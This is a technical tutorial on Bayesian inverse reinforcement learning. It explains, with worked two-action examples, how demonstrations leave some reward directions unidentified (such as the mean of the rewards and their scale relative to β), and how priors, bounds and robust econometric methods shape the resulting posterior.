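# What Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning can and cannot know about a reward: posterior uncertainty in directions that demonstrations do not identify

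## What is a reward posterior, and what can behavior not reveal?

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL) is a family of statistical methods for inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it acts. The agent, or demonstrator, might be a driver in traffic or a mouse in a maze. These methods take a record of the demonstrator's choices and return a probability distribution, called the posterior, over reward functions, which are numerical descriptions of what the demonstrator wants. The width of the posterior shows how much the plausible reward functions differ. When it is wide, an engineer who builds on the result has reason to be careful or to collect more data.

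Some changes to a reward function have no effect on behavior. On a finite problem, a reward function is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space, and a change to it as a move in some direction. Watching the demonstrator for longer provides no evidence about the directions that leave behavior unchanged, so the width of the posterior in those directions reflects the assumptions that went into the calculation. Finding these directions requires a model of the environment and a model of how rewards turn into actions.

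### Rewards, policies and Q-values

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state s' given the current state s and the action a. A reward function R assigns a number to each transition from s to s'. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now is worth 8.1 now. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state.

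Papers differ on what the reward may depend on. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allows it to depend on the state, the action and the next state, while some earlier work allows only the current state. The narrower form rules out some competing rewards before any data arrive.

The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes the action now and then follows some policy. For the optimal Q-value, written Q(s, a) here, everything after the first action is the best possible play. It satisfies the Bellman equation

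Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ max_a' Q(s', a') ],

where E averages over the next state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behavior and looks for the reward.

### From prior to posterior

A Bayesian begins with a prior p(R), a distribution that expresses which rewards seemed plausible before anyone saw a demonstration. The likelihood p(D | R) is the probability of the observed demonstrations D if R were the true reward. Bayes' rule combines them:

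p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D).

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for every reward and only makes the total probability equal one. The demonstrations affect the posterior only through the likelihood, so if two rewards give the demonstrations the same probability, their relative probability is the same in the posterior as in the prior.

To compute a likelihood one needs a demonstrator model. The most common choice in Bayesian IRL is the Boltzmann model, which Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought to the problem in 2007. The demonstrator picks better actions more often, but not always:

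P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_a' exp(βQ(s, a')).

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses the action with the higher Q-value. If one of two actions has a Q-value 1 higher than the other's, the demonstrator takes it 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. The likelihood of a data set is the product of these probabilities over all the recorded state-action pairs. The transition probabilities cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

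In their 2007 paper, Ramachandran and Amir write the posterior as the prior times the exponential of the summed Q-values, and fold everything else into a constant. That includes the sum over actions in the Boltzmann formula, which is not constant because it changes with R. Read literally, their formula gives higher scores to larger rewards for no reason. Adding 1 to the reward of every transition raises every Q-value by 1/(1 − γ), which at β = 1 and γ = 0.9 multiplies the score by e¹⁰, about 22,000, for each demonstrated action, even though no demonstrator would act differently. Bajgar and colleagues keep the sum in the formula, so the added constant cancels.

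Two other models are widely used. The first assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator, who takes only actions with the highest Q-value. A reward has likelihood zero if any observed action is suboptimal under it, so a single mistake by a real person rules out the true reward. Apart from its rule for breaking ties between equally good actions, the model does little to distinguish among the remaining rewards.

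The soft-optimal demonstrator goes back to *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). In Skalse and Abate's version, the demonstrator maximizes reward plus α times the entropy (randomness) of its choices. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann model, with 1/α in place of β, but its Q-values differ because α log Σ exp(Q/α) replaces the maximum over next actions in the Bellman equation.

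Suppose the next state offers two actions worth 1 each. The Boltzmann demonstrator values that state at 1 because it plans as if it will act perfectly from then on, even though it will keep making mistakes. The soft-optimal demonstrator with α = 1 values it at 1 + log 2, or about 1.69. It therefore prefers states with several good options, and over a long horizon this preference can lead it to take different routes from the Boltzmann demonstrator.

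Behavior also doesn't reveal why an agent's choices are random. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a model from econometrics gives exactly the same choice probabilities as the soft-optimal model. In the econometric model, the agent always picks its favorite option, but a random shock to its tastes (from a Gumbel distribution of matching scale) changes the favorite from one occasion to the next. No record of states and actions could distinguish the two models. None of the three demonstrator models describes a person accurately, either. Skalse and Abate treat all three as misspecified in practice, and find that some errors in the model seriously distort the inferred reward.

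### One state, two actions

A small example shows what the likelihood can and cannot identify. There is one state and there are two actions, a and b. The demonstrator chooses one, receives r_a or r_b, and the episode ends. Because there are no later rewards, the Q-values equal the rewards. The rewards differ by d = r_a − r_b and have mean m = (r_a + r_b)/2. The pair (d, m) carries the same information as (r_a, r_b), since r_a = m + d/2 and r_b = m − d/2.

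Put these into the Boltzmann formula, and a factor exp(βm) appears in every term and cancels:

P(a) = exp(βr_a) / (exp(βr_a) + exp(βr_b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)).

If the demonstrator chooses a on n_a occasions and b on n_b, the likelihood is P(a)^(n_a) × (1 − P(a))^(n_b), which depends on the rewards only through the difference between them, d. At β = 1, a demonstrator with rewards (1, 0) and one with rewards (101, 100) both choose a 73% of the time, so an observer could not tell them apart. Repeating the same choice forever, with discounting, does not help, because both Q-values gain the same term for the future and their difference is still d.

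The soft-optimal model gives the same formula here, with β = 1/α. A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals even less about the reward. Seeing it choose a shows that d is not negative, but seeing it choose a again, however many times, adds no information about how large d is.

### Flat directions and weakly informed directions

A flat direction is a change to the reward that leaves the likelihood of every possible demonstration in the given environment unchanged. In the two-action example, raising or lowering m is a flat direction. The identified part of the reward is what remains when we disregard all flat directions, and unlimited demonstrations would determine it. Under the Boltzmann model with a known β, the identified part is d.

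Although d is identified, a small number of choices can leave it uncertain. If β = 1 and the demonstrator chooses a seven times out of ten, the likelihood peaks at d = log(7/3), about 0.85, but the data are only 2.3 times more probable at the peak than at d = 0 (complete indifference). With 70 choices of a out of 100, they are about 3,700 times more probable at the peak. If the proportions stay the same, the usual large-sample formula puts the standard error of d at roughly 0.69 after ten choices and 0.069 after a thousand. By contrast, at any fixed d, the likelihood ratio between m = 0.5 and m = 100.5 is exactly 1 no matter how many choices are observed.

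After ten choices, d is a weakly informed direction because changing it affects the likelihood, but too little to determine its value from those choices. Bajgar and colleagues make the same distinction between ambiguity that persists in the limit of many demonstrations and the additional uncertainty from having only a few.

In a finite data set, a weakly identified direction can be hard to tell apart from an unidentified one. Suppose the true d is 10 and β = 1. The demonstrator then picks b about once in 22,000 choices, so a record of 500 choices has probability 0.98 of containing only a. Under d = 20 that probability is practically 1, so such a record gives a nearly flat likelihood between d = 10 and d = 20. Enough further demonstrations of the same kind would eventually separate the two values, but no number of them would give any information about m.

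Three kinds of change account for most of the trouble in practice:

- **Scale.** Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves a perfectly optimal demonstrator's choices alone, and leaves a Boltzmann demonstrator's choices alone if β shrinks by the same factor.
- **Shaping.** Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition, for some function Φ of the state, and shifts all the Q-values in a state together; moving m is the simplest instance.
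- **Unseen features.** If no demonstrated state has some property, the demonstrations bear on the reward for that property only through the demonstrator's choices to go elsewhere, and sometimes not at all.

Whether a direction in reward space is flat depends on the demonstrator model. For example, doubling the rewards from (1, 0) to (2, 0) does not change an optimal demonstrator's behavior, but a Boltzmann demonstrator with β held at 1 goes from choosing a 73% of the time to 88%. Fixing β therefore makes the scale of the reward identifiable by assumption, and the analyst may or may not have had grounds for that assumption.

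What demonstrations can identify also depends on the environment. Suppose the demonstrator in the example can also decline both actions for a payoff known to be zero. With β = 1 and rewards (1, 0), it declines 21% of the time. With rewards (3, 2), which have the same d but a higher m, it declines 3.5% of the time. Its choices now carry information about m, which they didn't with only two actions, because the payoff for declining stays fixed while the other two rise.

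*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) examines how much ambiguity about a reward can be removed by observing perfectly optimal agents in new environments. Amin and Singh call the ambiguity that new environments can remove "experimental" and the ambiguity that they can never remove "representational". In their setting, multiplying the reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to the reward of every state, is representational. Adding a constant doesn't affect behavior there because the agents collect a reward in every state and have no outside option with a fixed payoff. Amin and Singh regard representational ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. That seems right for predicting what an optimal agent will do. It is less obviously right for interpreting the width of a posterior, which depends on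 the units chosen for the reward.

For soft-optimal demonstrators, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that even perfect knowledge of the policy in one environment does not identify the reward. They also showed that demonstrations under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can identify it up to a constant. Whether a direction is flat, as defined above, therefore depends on the environment, and flat directions include some ambiguity that a better experiment would remove as well as some that would remain in any experiment.

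### From picking one reward to keeping them all

Russell posed the inverse problem for reinforcement learning in 1998, though control theorists had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s as inverse optimal control. In 2000, Ng and Russell worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They called the size of that set "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue for every algorithm they proposed.

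For rewards that depend on the state alone, their condition for a policy π to be optimal is, in the form in which Amin and Singh restate it,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here P_π and P_a are the tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R turns the rewards into long-run values under π. The whole expression tests, for each state, whether following π now is at least as good as taking a once and following π afterwards.

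If R satisfies the inequalities, so does any positive multiple of R. R = 0 also satisfies them for every policy in every environment, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. In the two-action example, always choosing a is consistent with every reward pair that has d ≥ 0, which is half of the plane, including (0, 0).

Under the Boltzmann model, the all-zero reward no longer explains every possible behavior. A demonstrator with zero rewards would choose uniformly at random, so 70 choices of a out of 100 are strong evidence against d = 0. But they provide no evidence against adding a million to both rewards, because that leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

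Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. They also added a penalty that, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favors small rewards and pushes most states' rewards to zero. The result is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. Its output is a single reward function, with no indication of how many others also fit the observed behavior.

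Ramachandran and Amir thought that a typical problem contains too little information to determine a single reward. They give a small example in which the best action in state s1 leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to two other states, s2 and s3, with probability 0.3 each. The optimal policy keeps returning to s1. The reason could be that s1 itself has a high reward, or that s2 or s3 does and s1 is the way to get there. All three explanations are reasonable, and Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping all of them and giving each a probability.

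Computing a posterior over rewards requires a prior, and "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposes several. A uniform prior treats all rewards within a range as equally likely. Gaussian and Laplace priors suit problems in which most states matter little, and a Beta prior suits planning tasks with a few valuable goals. The paper also proves that when the demonstrator is optimal and the whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, so its rule for choosing among rewards that explain the behavior equally well was implicitly a prior.

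## What does the posterior do in a direction the data do not inform?

In the two-action example, the demonstrator's choices carry information about d, the difference between the two rewards, but not about m, their mean. Any reward function splits in the same way into an identified part, θ, and a flat part, ψ, which is the reward's position along the flat directions. Together, θ and ψ determine the reward. In the example, θ is d and ψ is m.

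### The conditional prior stays fixed

Moving along a flat direction leaves the likelihood unchanged, so p(D | θ, ψ) = p(D | θ). The prior factors into p(θ) p(ψ | θ), as any joint distribution does. Bayes' rule then gives

p(θ, ψ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) p(ψ | θ) / p(D) = p(θ | D) p(ψ | θ),

and dividing through by p(θ | D) leaves

p(ψ | θ, D) = p(ψ | θ).

The right-hand side is the conditional prior, the distribution of the flat part for a given value of the identified part. It does not depend on the demonstrations, however many there are, provided they all come from the same environment. This is a general result about Bayesian models, and Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, state it in a form that also covers models with infinitely many parameters.

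An analyst usually wants the distribution of ψ on its own, without conditioning on an exact value of θ. Averaging over θ gives

p(ψ | D) = ∫ p(ψ | θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

The demonstrations enter this formula only through the weights p(θ | D). If θ and ψ are independent under the prior, every conditional prior in the average is the same distribution, so changing the weights has no effect. If they are dependent, the average can shift or narrow as demonstrations accumulate, even though the demonstrations inform ψ only through θ.

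With unlimited demonstrations, the weights concentrate on the true θ, and the distribution of ψ converges to its prior conditional on that value. Consistency theorems for Bayesian IRL likewise cover only what the demonstrations identify. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *KD-BIRL* that their algorithm's posterior concentrates on the set of rewards that give demonstrations the same probabilities as the true reward does. The theorem does not establish how probability is distributed within that set.

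### Gaussian priors on two actions

If r_a and r_b have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, then d has prior variance 2 and m has prior variance 0.5. The prior covariance of d and m is (Var r_a − Var r_b)/2, which is zero here. So d and m are independent under the prior, and the posterior for m is the same as its prior, N(0, 0.5), for any data set.

The individual rewards do become less uncertain, up to a limit. Since r_a = m + d/2,

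Var(r_a | D) = 0.5 + Var(d | D)/4.

The standard deviation of r_a starts at 1. With β = 1, ten choices, seven of them a, reduce it to about 0.77. A thousand choices in the same proportions reduce it to 0.708, and no number of choices can reduce it below 0.707. After a thousand choices, the posterior correlation between r_a and r_b is 0.995, because the two rewards can only move up or down together. Separate plots of the two rewards would show two wide curves, and a reader could easily miss that the demonstrations had determined the difference between the rewards to within about 0.07.

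The same posterior can also look more informative than it is. Suppose the demonstrations establish that d = 0.85. The posterior then centers r_a on 0.42 and r_b on −0.42, and the probability that r_a is positive rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The signs come from the prior, which centers both rewards on zero. The choices fit a demonstrator who likes both actions, or dislikes both, exactly as well as one who likes a and dislikes b.

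Now change the prior variances to 1 for r_a and 4 for r_b. The variance of m becomes 1.25, and its covariance with d becomes −1.5. The standard formula for a conditional normal distribution gives

E[m | d] = −0.3d and Var(m | d) = 1.25 − 1.5²/5 = 0.8.

Learning d exactly therefore cuts the standard deviation of m from 1.12 to 0.89. The prior on r_b is wider than the prior on r_a, so under the posterior a large positive d is mostly due to a low r_b, which lowers the mean. If a second analyst gives the wide prior to r_a instead, a large positive d raises the mean. After both analysts learn that d = 2, the first has m centered on −0.6 and the second has it centered on +0.6, each with a smaller standard deviation than before. More demonstrations of the same kind could not bring the two estimates together.

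Despite this apparent learning, some quantity always keeps its prior distribution. In the first analyst's model it is 0.8r_a + 0.2r_b, which is independent of d and keeps its standard deviation of 0.89 throughout. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, describes the existence of such quantities as the drawback of doing Bayesian analysis on a model that the data cannot fully identify. Comparing prior and posterior curves for m, or for each reward, can mislead because the unchanged quantity may be one that nobody would think to plot.

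An extreme prior can appear to remove the flat direction. If the analyst puts all prior probability on pairs with r_b = 0, then m equals d/2 and the demonstrations determine both. Florens and Simoni call this kind of identification completely artificial. Anchoring one reward at zero is also a common normalization convention, and its effects on reported uncertainty are discussed later.

### Bounded priors

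Many implementations restrict rewards to a range. The uniform prior that Ramachandran and Amir proposed needs one, and Mandyam and colleagues' consistency theorem assumes that the set of possible rewards is bounded. In a flat direction, most of what we appear to know about the reward can come from this range.

Let r_a and r_b be independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. Before any data, their mean m has a standard deviation of 0.41. Suppose enough demonstrations establish that their difference d = r_a − r_b is 1.8. Because of the bounds, r_a must then lie between 0.8 and 1, r_b between −1 and −0.8, and m between −0.1 and 0.1. In general, |m| ≤ 1 − |d|/2, and given d, the prior on m is uniform on that interval. At d = 1.8 its standard deviation is 0.06, a sevenfold reduction that comes entirely from the bounds.

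Because of the bounds, data can also increase uncertainty about m. If the demonstrator is indifferent, so that d = 0, then m is uniform on [−1, 1] and its standard deviation rises from 0.41 to 0.58. This happens because the prior gave some probability to large differences, which would confine m to values near 0, and the data rule those differences out.

| Prior on r_a and r_b | Value of d learned | SD of m before | SD of m after |
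|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variances 1 and 1 | any | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Normal, variances 1 and 4 | any | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 0 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 1.8 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Uniform on [−10, 10] | 1.8 | 4.08 | 5.25 |

The last two rows describe the same demonstrator and the same data. Learning that d = 1.8 nearly determines m when the bounds are ±1, but leaves m more uncertain than before when they are ±10.

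Bounds cause a worse problem when the truth lies outside them. Under the [−1, 1] prior, the largest possible d is 2, which requires r_a = 1 and r_b = −1. If the demonstrator's true d is 3 and β = 1, the posterior concentrates near that corner. After a thousand choices, about 953 of them a, it puts d within a few hundredths of 2 and confines m to roughly ±0.01 or ±0.02. Both rewards then look almost certain, but the estimate of d is wrong and the demonstrations provide no evidence for the certainty about m.

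In a weakly informed direction, a prior can be just as influential until there is enough data. The demonstrator in the first section, whose true d is 10, would probably choose a 500 times in a row. Under the independent N(0, 1) priors, the posterior for d after those choices is centered at about 5.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6. This is many standard deviations from the true value, because the prior makes a difference as large as 10 very improbable and the data barely favor 10 over 6. A million choices would include about 45 of b and move the posterior to about 9.9.

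### Why a flat prior on everything fails

An analyst who distrusts all these priors may want one that assigns the same density to every point of the (r_a, r_b) plane. Such a prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite. Here the posterior is improper too, because the likelihood does not fall off in the direction the data do not inform. Improper priors are often harmless in other problems, many of which have a likelihood that falls off fast enough in every direction for the posterior to have a finite total.

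The flat prior is still constant in the coordinates d and m, so the posterior is proportional to the likelihood L(d). For seven choices of a and three of b with β = 1, L(d) integrates to about 0.004 over all d, so d alone has a proper posterior. But L(d) does not depend on m, so integrating over all m as well gives infinity, which no constant can rescale to one. More data would change the 0.004, but the full integral would still be infinite.

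The same argument applies to any flat direction. If the conditional prior p(ψ | θ) has infinite total mass, so does the posterior. This can also happen in a weakly informed direction. If the record contains only choices of a, L(d) approaches 1 as d grows, so its integral over d is infinite. A single observed choice of b would make that integral finite, but no demonstration can do the same for the integral over m. A sampler run on such a posterior may still return plausible-looking numbers, because it only compares the densities of two points and never computes the total mass.

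Replacing the improper prior with a very wide proper one avoids the infinity but does not make the prior neutral. With independent normal priors of standard deviation 1,000, m has a standard deviation of 707 before and after any number of demonstrations. Once the demonstrations have settled d at a modest value, the posterior probability that r_a lies between −10 and 10 is about 1%. Few people who choose a "vague" prior mean to assert that. Gelfand and Sahu (1999), whose work San Martín and González (2010) review in *Bayesian identifiability*, warned that nearly improper priors give ill-behaved posteriors in unidentified models, and that very informative priors dominate the inference.

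### Should a prior settle what the data cannot?

Dennis Lindley, a leading advocate of subjective Bayesian statistics, said in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach." San Martín and González call the sentence famous and the debate around it inconclusive. Lindley was right in the sense that a proper prior always yields a proper posterior, which can be used in calculations like any other probability distribution.

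There is also a positive argument for a conditional prior. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) sets out the axioms of rational choice from which subjective Bayesians derive probabilities. One axiom requires that for every uncertain event there be a standard event, such as a draw from a well-mixed urn, that the decision-maker considers equally likely. Anyone who accepts all the axioms must behave as if they had a single probability for every event, including the event that m is positive. The subjective Bayesian can add that decisions often require such a probability. A robot choosing between action a and a new option worth exactly zero needs an expected value for r_a, and it cannot get one from d alone.

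The weak point is the axiom about standard events. It requires an analyst who has no idea whether m is positive to name an urn that matches this ignorance. In most statistical problems an arbitrary answer matters little because the data soon outweigh it, but in a flat direction the data leave it unchanged. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) makes this objection about economic policy, arguing that a decision rule built on one conditional prior depends on that prior even with unlimited data.

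Econometricians have developed an alternative for models in which the data determine only a set of possible parameter values. In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020) keep a single prior for the identified part and allow, for the flat part, every conditional prior that puts no probability on values of ψ ruled out by the model's restrictions. Each conditional prior yields a posterior, and the analyst reports the lowest and highest probability that any of these posteriors gives to an event.

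With the [−1, 1] prior, seven choices of a out of ten and β = 1, the ordinary posterior gives a probability of 0.72 that r_a is positive. For a positive d, r_a can lie anywhere from d − 1 to 1, so it is certain to be positive only if d exceeds 1. The posterior probability of this is 0.21, which is the lower bound on the probability that r_a is positive. The upper bound is 0.998, the posterior probability that d exceeds −1, because r_a can be positive whenever it does. Whether r_a is greater than r_b depends only on d, so the probability that it is greater is 0.85 under every conditional prior. The demonstrations therefore support a preference for a over b but leave the sign of r_a largely open.

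Robust bounds also address a disagreement between Bayesian and frequentist statistics. Suppose the demonstrations have established that d = 1.8, so r_a lies between 0.8 and 1. The ordinary posterior spreads r_a evenly over that range, and its central 90% interval is 0.81 to 0.99. If the true r_a is 0.995, the interval excludes it however many demonstrations arrive. A frequentist wants an interval that contains the true value 90% of the time, whatever that value is, and a Bayesian interval that sits inside the set of possible values can't guarantee this. Giacomini and Kitagawa's robust interval must have at least 90% probability under every conditional prior, so here it covers the full range from 0.8 to 1.

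However, the bounds can be too wide to use. Without limits on the rewards, the probability that r_a is positive has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 for any data set. In practice, the width depends on the problem. When Giacomini and Kitagawa applied their method to a standard model of monetary policy, all the 90% robust intervals they reported included zero. Under the weakest restrictions, the conditional prior had largely determined the usual Bayesian results. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) reports similar robust and ordinary intervals for the effects of a supply shock in the oil market, because the model's restrictions already allowed only a narrow range of values.

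The robust method's bounds still depend on which rewards the analyst considers possible. In the example above, widening the range from ±1 to ±10 reduces the lower bound from 0.21 to zero, because d would have to exceed 10 to guarantee a positive r_a. The method also keeps a single prior for the identified part, on the grounds that the prior's influence disappears as data accumulate. This justification is weaker in IRL, where an analyst may have a few dozen demonstrations and many weakly informed directions.

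Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that a single prior and the full set of priors can both misrepresent what a researcher knows, and propose a compromise. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes one version, which starts from a benchmark conditional prior and admits all others within a distance λ of it. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. At λ = 0 only the benchmark remains, and as λ grows the set approaches the full one. If the benchmark is the N(0, 0.5) distribution for m, the mean of m can lie between −√λ and √λ. The analyst has to choose λ, and demonstrations don't inform that choice either.

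Another option is to report a set of rewards, with no distribution on the flat part. For a perfectly optimal demonstrator with a known policy, Ng and Russell's inequalities describe the set of feasible rewards, and some later work in IRL estimates this whole set. Econometrics has a Bayesian version that allows for limited data. Kline and Tamer (2016), in *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models*, turn a posterior for the identified part into posterior statements about the set, with no prior on the parameter inside it. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to choice data. It draws choice probabilities from their posterior and, for each draw, computes the set of parameters that could have produced them. In the two-action example with β = 1 and no bounds, each draw would give a value of d and hence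 a line of reward pairs with that difference.

This approach can reveal that the model is wrong. In the earlier example, where the demonstrator had a true d of 3 and rewards were restricted to [−1, 1], the ordinary posterior became very narrow for both rewards. If an analyst first estimated the choice probabilities without imposing the bounds, practically every draw would imply a d above 2. No pair of rewards in the range can produce such a d, so the set of feasible rewards would be empty for those draws. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* proposes using the posterior probability of an empty set as a warning that the model is wrong.

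A set of rewards has no probabilities attached and therefore no mean, so a planner needs another rule for choosing, such as taking the action with the best worst case. If the set is unbounded, any action whose reward can change along a flat direction may have an infinitely bad worst case. The planner then has to assume something about the size of rewards. With a posterior from a single prior, that assumption is at least written as a distribution that others can criticize.

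Giacomini and Kitagawa take no position on whether to use a single prior or many, and suggest reporting both results side by side. The bounds or the set are a better summary of what demonstrations reveal about a person's goals, because a single posterior mixes the evidence with the conditional prior without showing how much each contributes. A single posterior is more useful for decisions, provided someone can explain where the conditional prior came from.

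### Where an informative prior can come from

The prior can come from other people's demonstrations, or from the same person's demonstrations in other tasks. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) use a hierarchical model that assumes each task's reward is drawn from a common distribution and infers that distribution too. In simulations with 20 related tasks, policies based on this model lost less reward than policies from their earlier model, which assumed that all the demonstrations shared one reward. The advantage grew with more demonstrations, while the earlier model slowly got worse.

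Those results concern the quality of the resulting policies. Pooling does much less for a direction that is flat in every task. Suppose each of many tasks offers the same two actions, and their rewards r_a and r_b are independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown variance τ². The difference d has variance 2τ² across tasks, so the demonstrations reveal τ². If τ² is 1, the model implies that the mean m has variance 0.5 across tasks, but this follows from the assumption of independence, since nobody has observed m in any task. If the two rewards had a correlation of 0.9 within each task, the same spread in d would imply a τ² of 10 and a variance of 9.5 for m, and demonstrations could not distinguish the two cases. Pooling helps with flat directions when the tasks differ enough that a direction that is flat in one task affects behavior in another.

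Known rewards from earlier tasks are more informative, because they include the part of the reward that demonstrations do not identify. Mandyam and colleagues consider medical settings in which clinicians' notes record the goals of past treatments, so an analyst has both demonstrations and rewards for a set of training tasks. The analyst could fit a normal prior to those rewards. They compare this approach with their own, which uses the training tasks to estimate the likelihood, and caution that an informative prior can introduce bias or make the result less sensitive to new demonstrations.

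The likelihood estimate of Mandyam and colleagues has a related side effect, because it weights each training task by how close its known reward is to the candidate reward. Two candidates that produce identical behavior can lie at different distances from the training rewards, so with a finite training set they can receive different likelihoods. Some of the posterior's concentration under this method may therefore come from the choice of training tasks. The paper's main performance measure would not detect this effect, because it compares the returns of the policies that the rewards produce, and equivalent rewards produce the same policy. An analyst should also check how the designers of the training tasks chose the known rewards. If they set the reward of an ordinary state to zero for convenience, the fitted prior will include that convention as if it were evidence about the reward.

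Knowledge of the task can fill gaps that the demonstrations leave. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) study a choice between two doors, with gold worth 10 behind one and a tiger worth −100 behind the other. The expert knows which is which and always opens the right door. The learner doesn't know, but can listen for the tiger first, for a true reward of −1. Copying the expert's overall pattern means opening a door at random, which earns −45 on average before discounting. If listening always reveals the tiger, listening first earns 9.

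Since the expert never listens, its demonstrations don't establish the reward for listening. Vuorio and colleagues therefore express this reward as a fraction k of the largest possible reward and put a separate prior on k. They suggest that data on safe behavior by non-experts could show which states a learner may explore. In their experiments, the learner's behavior closely follows the prior on k. When the average k is low, the learner listens little and finds the gold less often. As the average approaches 1, it listens longer and finds the gold more often, but at exactly 1, listening is worth as much as the gold, so the learner may keep listening and never open a door.

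## Do demonstrations reveal the scale of a reward?

Any proper prior on rewards includes an assumption about their scale. The independent N(0, 1) priors in the earlier examples make a difference of 10 between two rewards almost impossible. Demonstrations can correct this assumption only if the demonstrator's choices depend on the size of a reward difference and not just its sign.

### Perfectly optimal demonstrators

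Multiplying every reward by the same positive number c scales both sides of the Bellman equation by c. Every optimal Q-value is therefore also multiplied by c, and the best action in each state stays the same. This means that demonstrations from a perfectly optimal demonstrator are equally likely at every positive scale of the reward. Amin and Singh showed that observing the demonstrator in new environments cannot remove this ambiguity.

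In the two-action example, independent N(0, 1) priors on the rewards give d an N(0, 2) prior. A single choice of a rules out negative values of d, which reduces its standard deviation from 1.41 to 0.85, and further choices of a have no effect. The distribution of |d| never changes, because the choices depend only on the sign of d.

With many states, the same prior can make the posterior over the reward's scale so narrow that it looks like a precise measurement. If each of 100 states has an independent N(0, 1) prior on its reward, the length of the reward vector (the square root of the sum of squares) has a prior mean of about 10 and a standard deviation of 0.7. Optimal demonstrations carry information only about the vector's direction, which is independent of its length under this prior. So the posterior still puts the length at 10 ± 0.7 after any number of demonstrations.

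Setting c to zero gives the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. Amin and Singh point out that an algorithm guaranteed to recognize an agent with zero reward must misidentify some other agents, since the zero-reward agent may behave exactly like any of them. A rule for breaking ties can remove this problem. If an indifferent demonstrator picks at random, ten choices of a in a row have probability 1/1024 when d = 0, but probability 1 for every positive d, whether it is a millionth or a million.

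### Boltzmann demonstrators reveal only βR

Multiplying R by c multiplies every optimal Q-value by c, so βQ is the optimal Q-function for the reward βR. The Boltzmann formula contains the Q-values only as βQ, so the likelihood depends on β and R only through their product. Likewise, the likelihood for the soft-optimal demonstrator depends on α and R only through R/α, because α log Σ exp(Q/α) doubles when both α and the rewards double.

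Models of whole trajectories have this property too. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) assume that a person teaching a robot by demonstration provides a trajectory with probability proportional to exp(β × its total reward), where the designer sets β.

Fixing β makes the scale identifiable because it defines the unit of reward. Each unit of difference between two actions multiplies the odds of choosing the better one by e^β. A difference of one unit corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and 148 to 1 at β = 5.

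Suppose the demonstrator chooses a eight times out of ten. The likelihood peaks where the odds are 4 to 1, at βd = ln 4 = 1.39. An analyst who assumes β = 1 estimates d at 1.39, and one who assumes β = 5 estimates it at 0.28. With the N(0, 2) prior on d, their posteriors are as follows:

| Assumed β | Prior SD of d | Posterior mean of d | Posterior SD of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
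| 5 | 1.41 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The ten choices are the same in both rows. They give information about the product βd, and the assumed value of β turns this into a conclusion about d. This is why both posteriors seem informed about the scale, and why the one for β = 5, whose standard deviation has fallen eightfold, seems far better informed.

Many authors make this conversion openly. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that the data do not separately identify the reward's scale and the temperature (corresponding to 1/β). They set the temperature to 1, as is standard in their field, and interpret rewards and policy values in the resulting units. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the temperature, states and actions as known parts of the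 problem.

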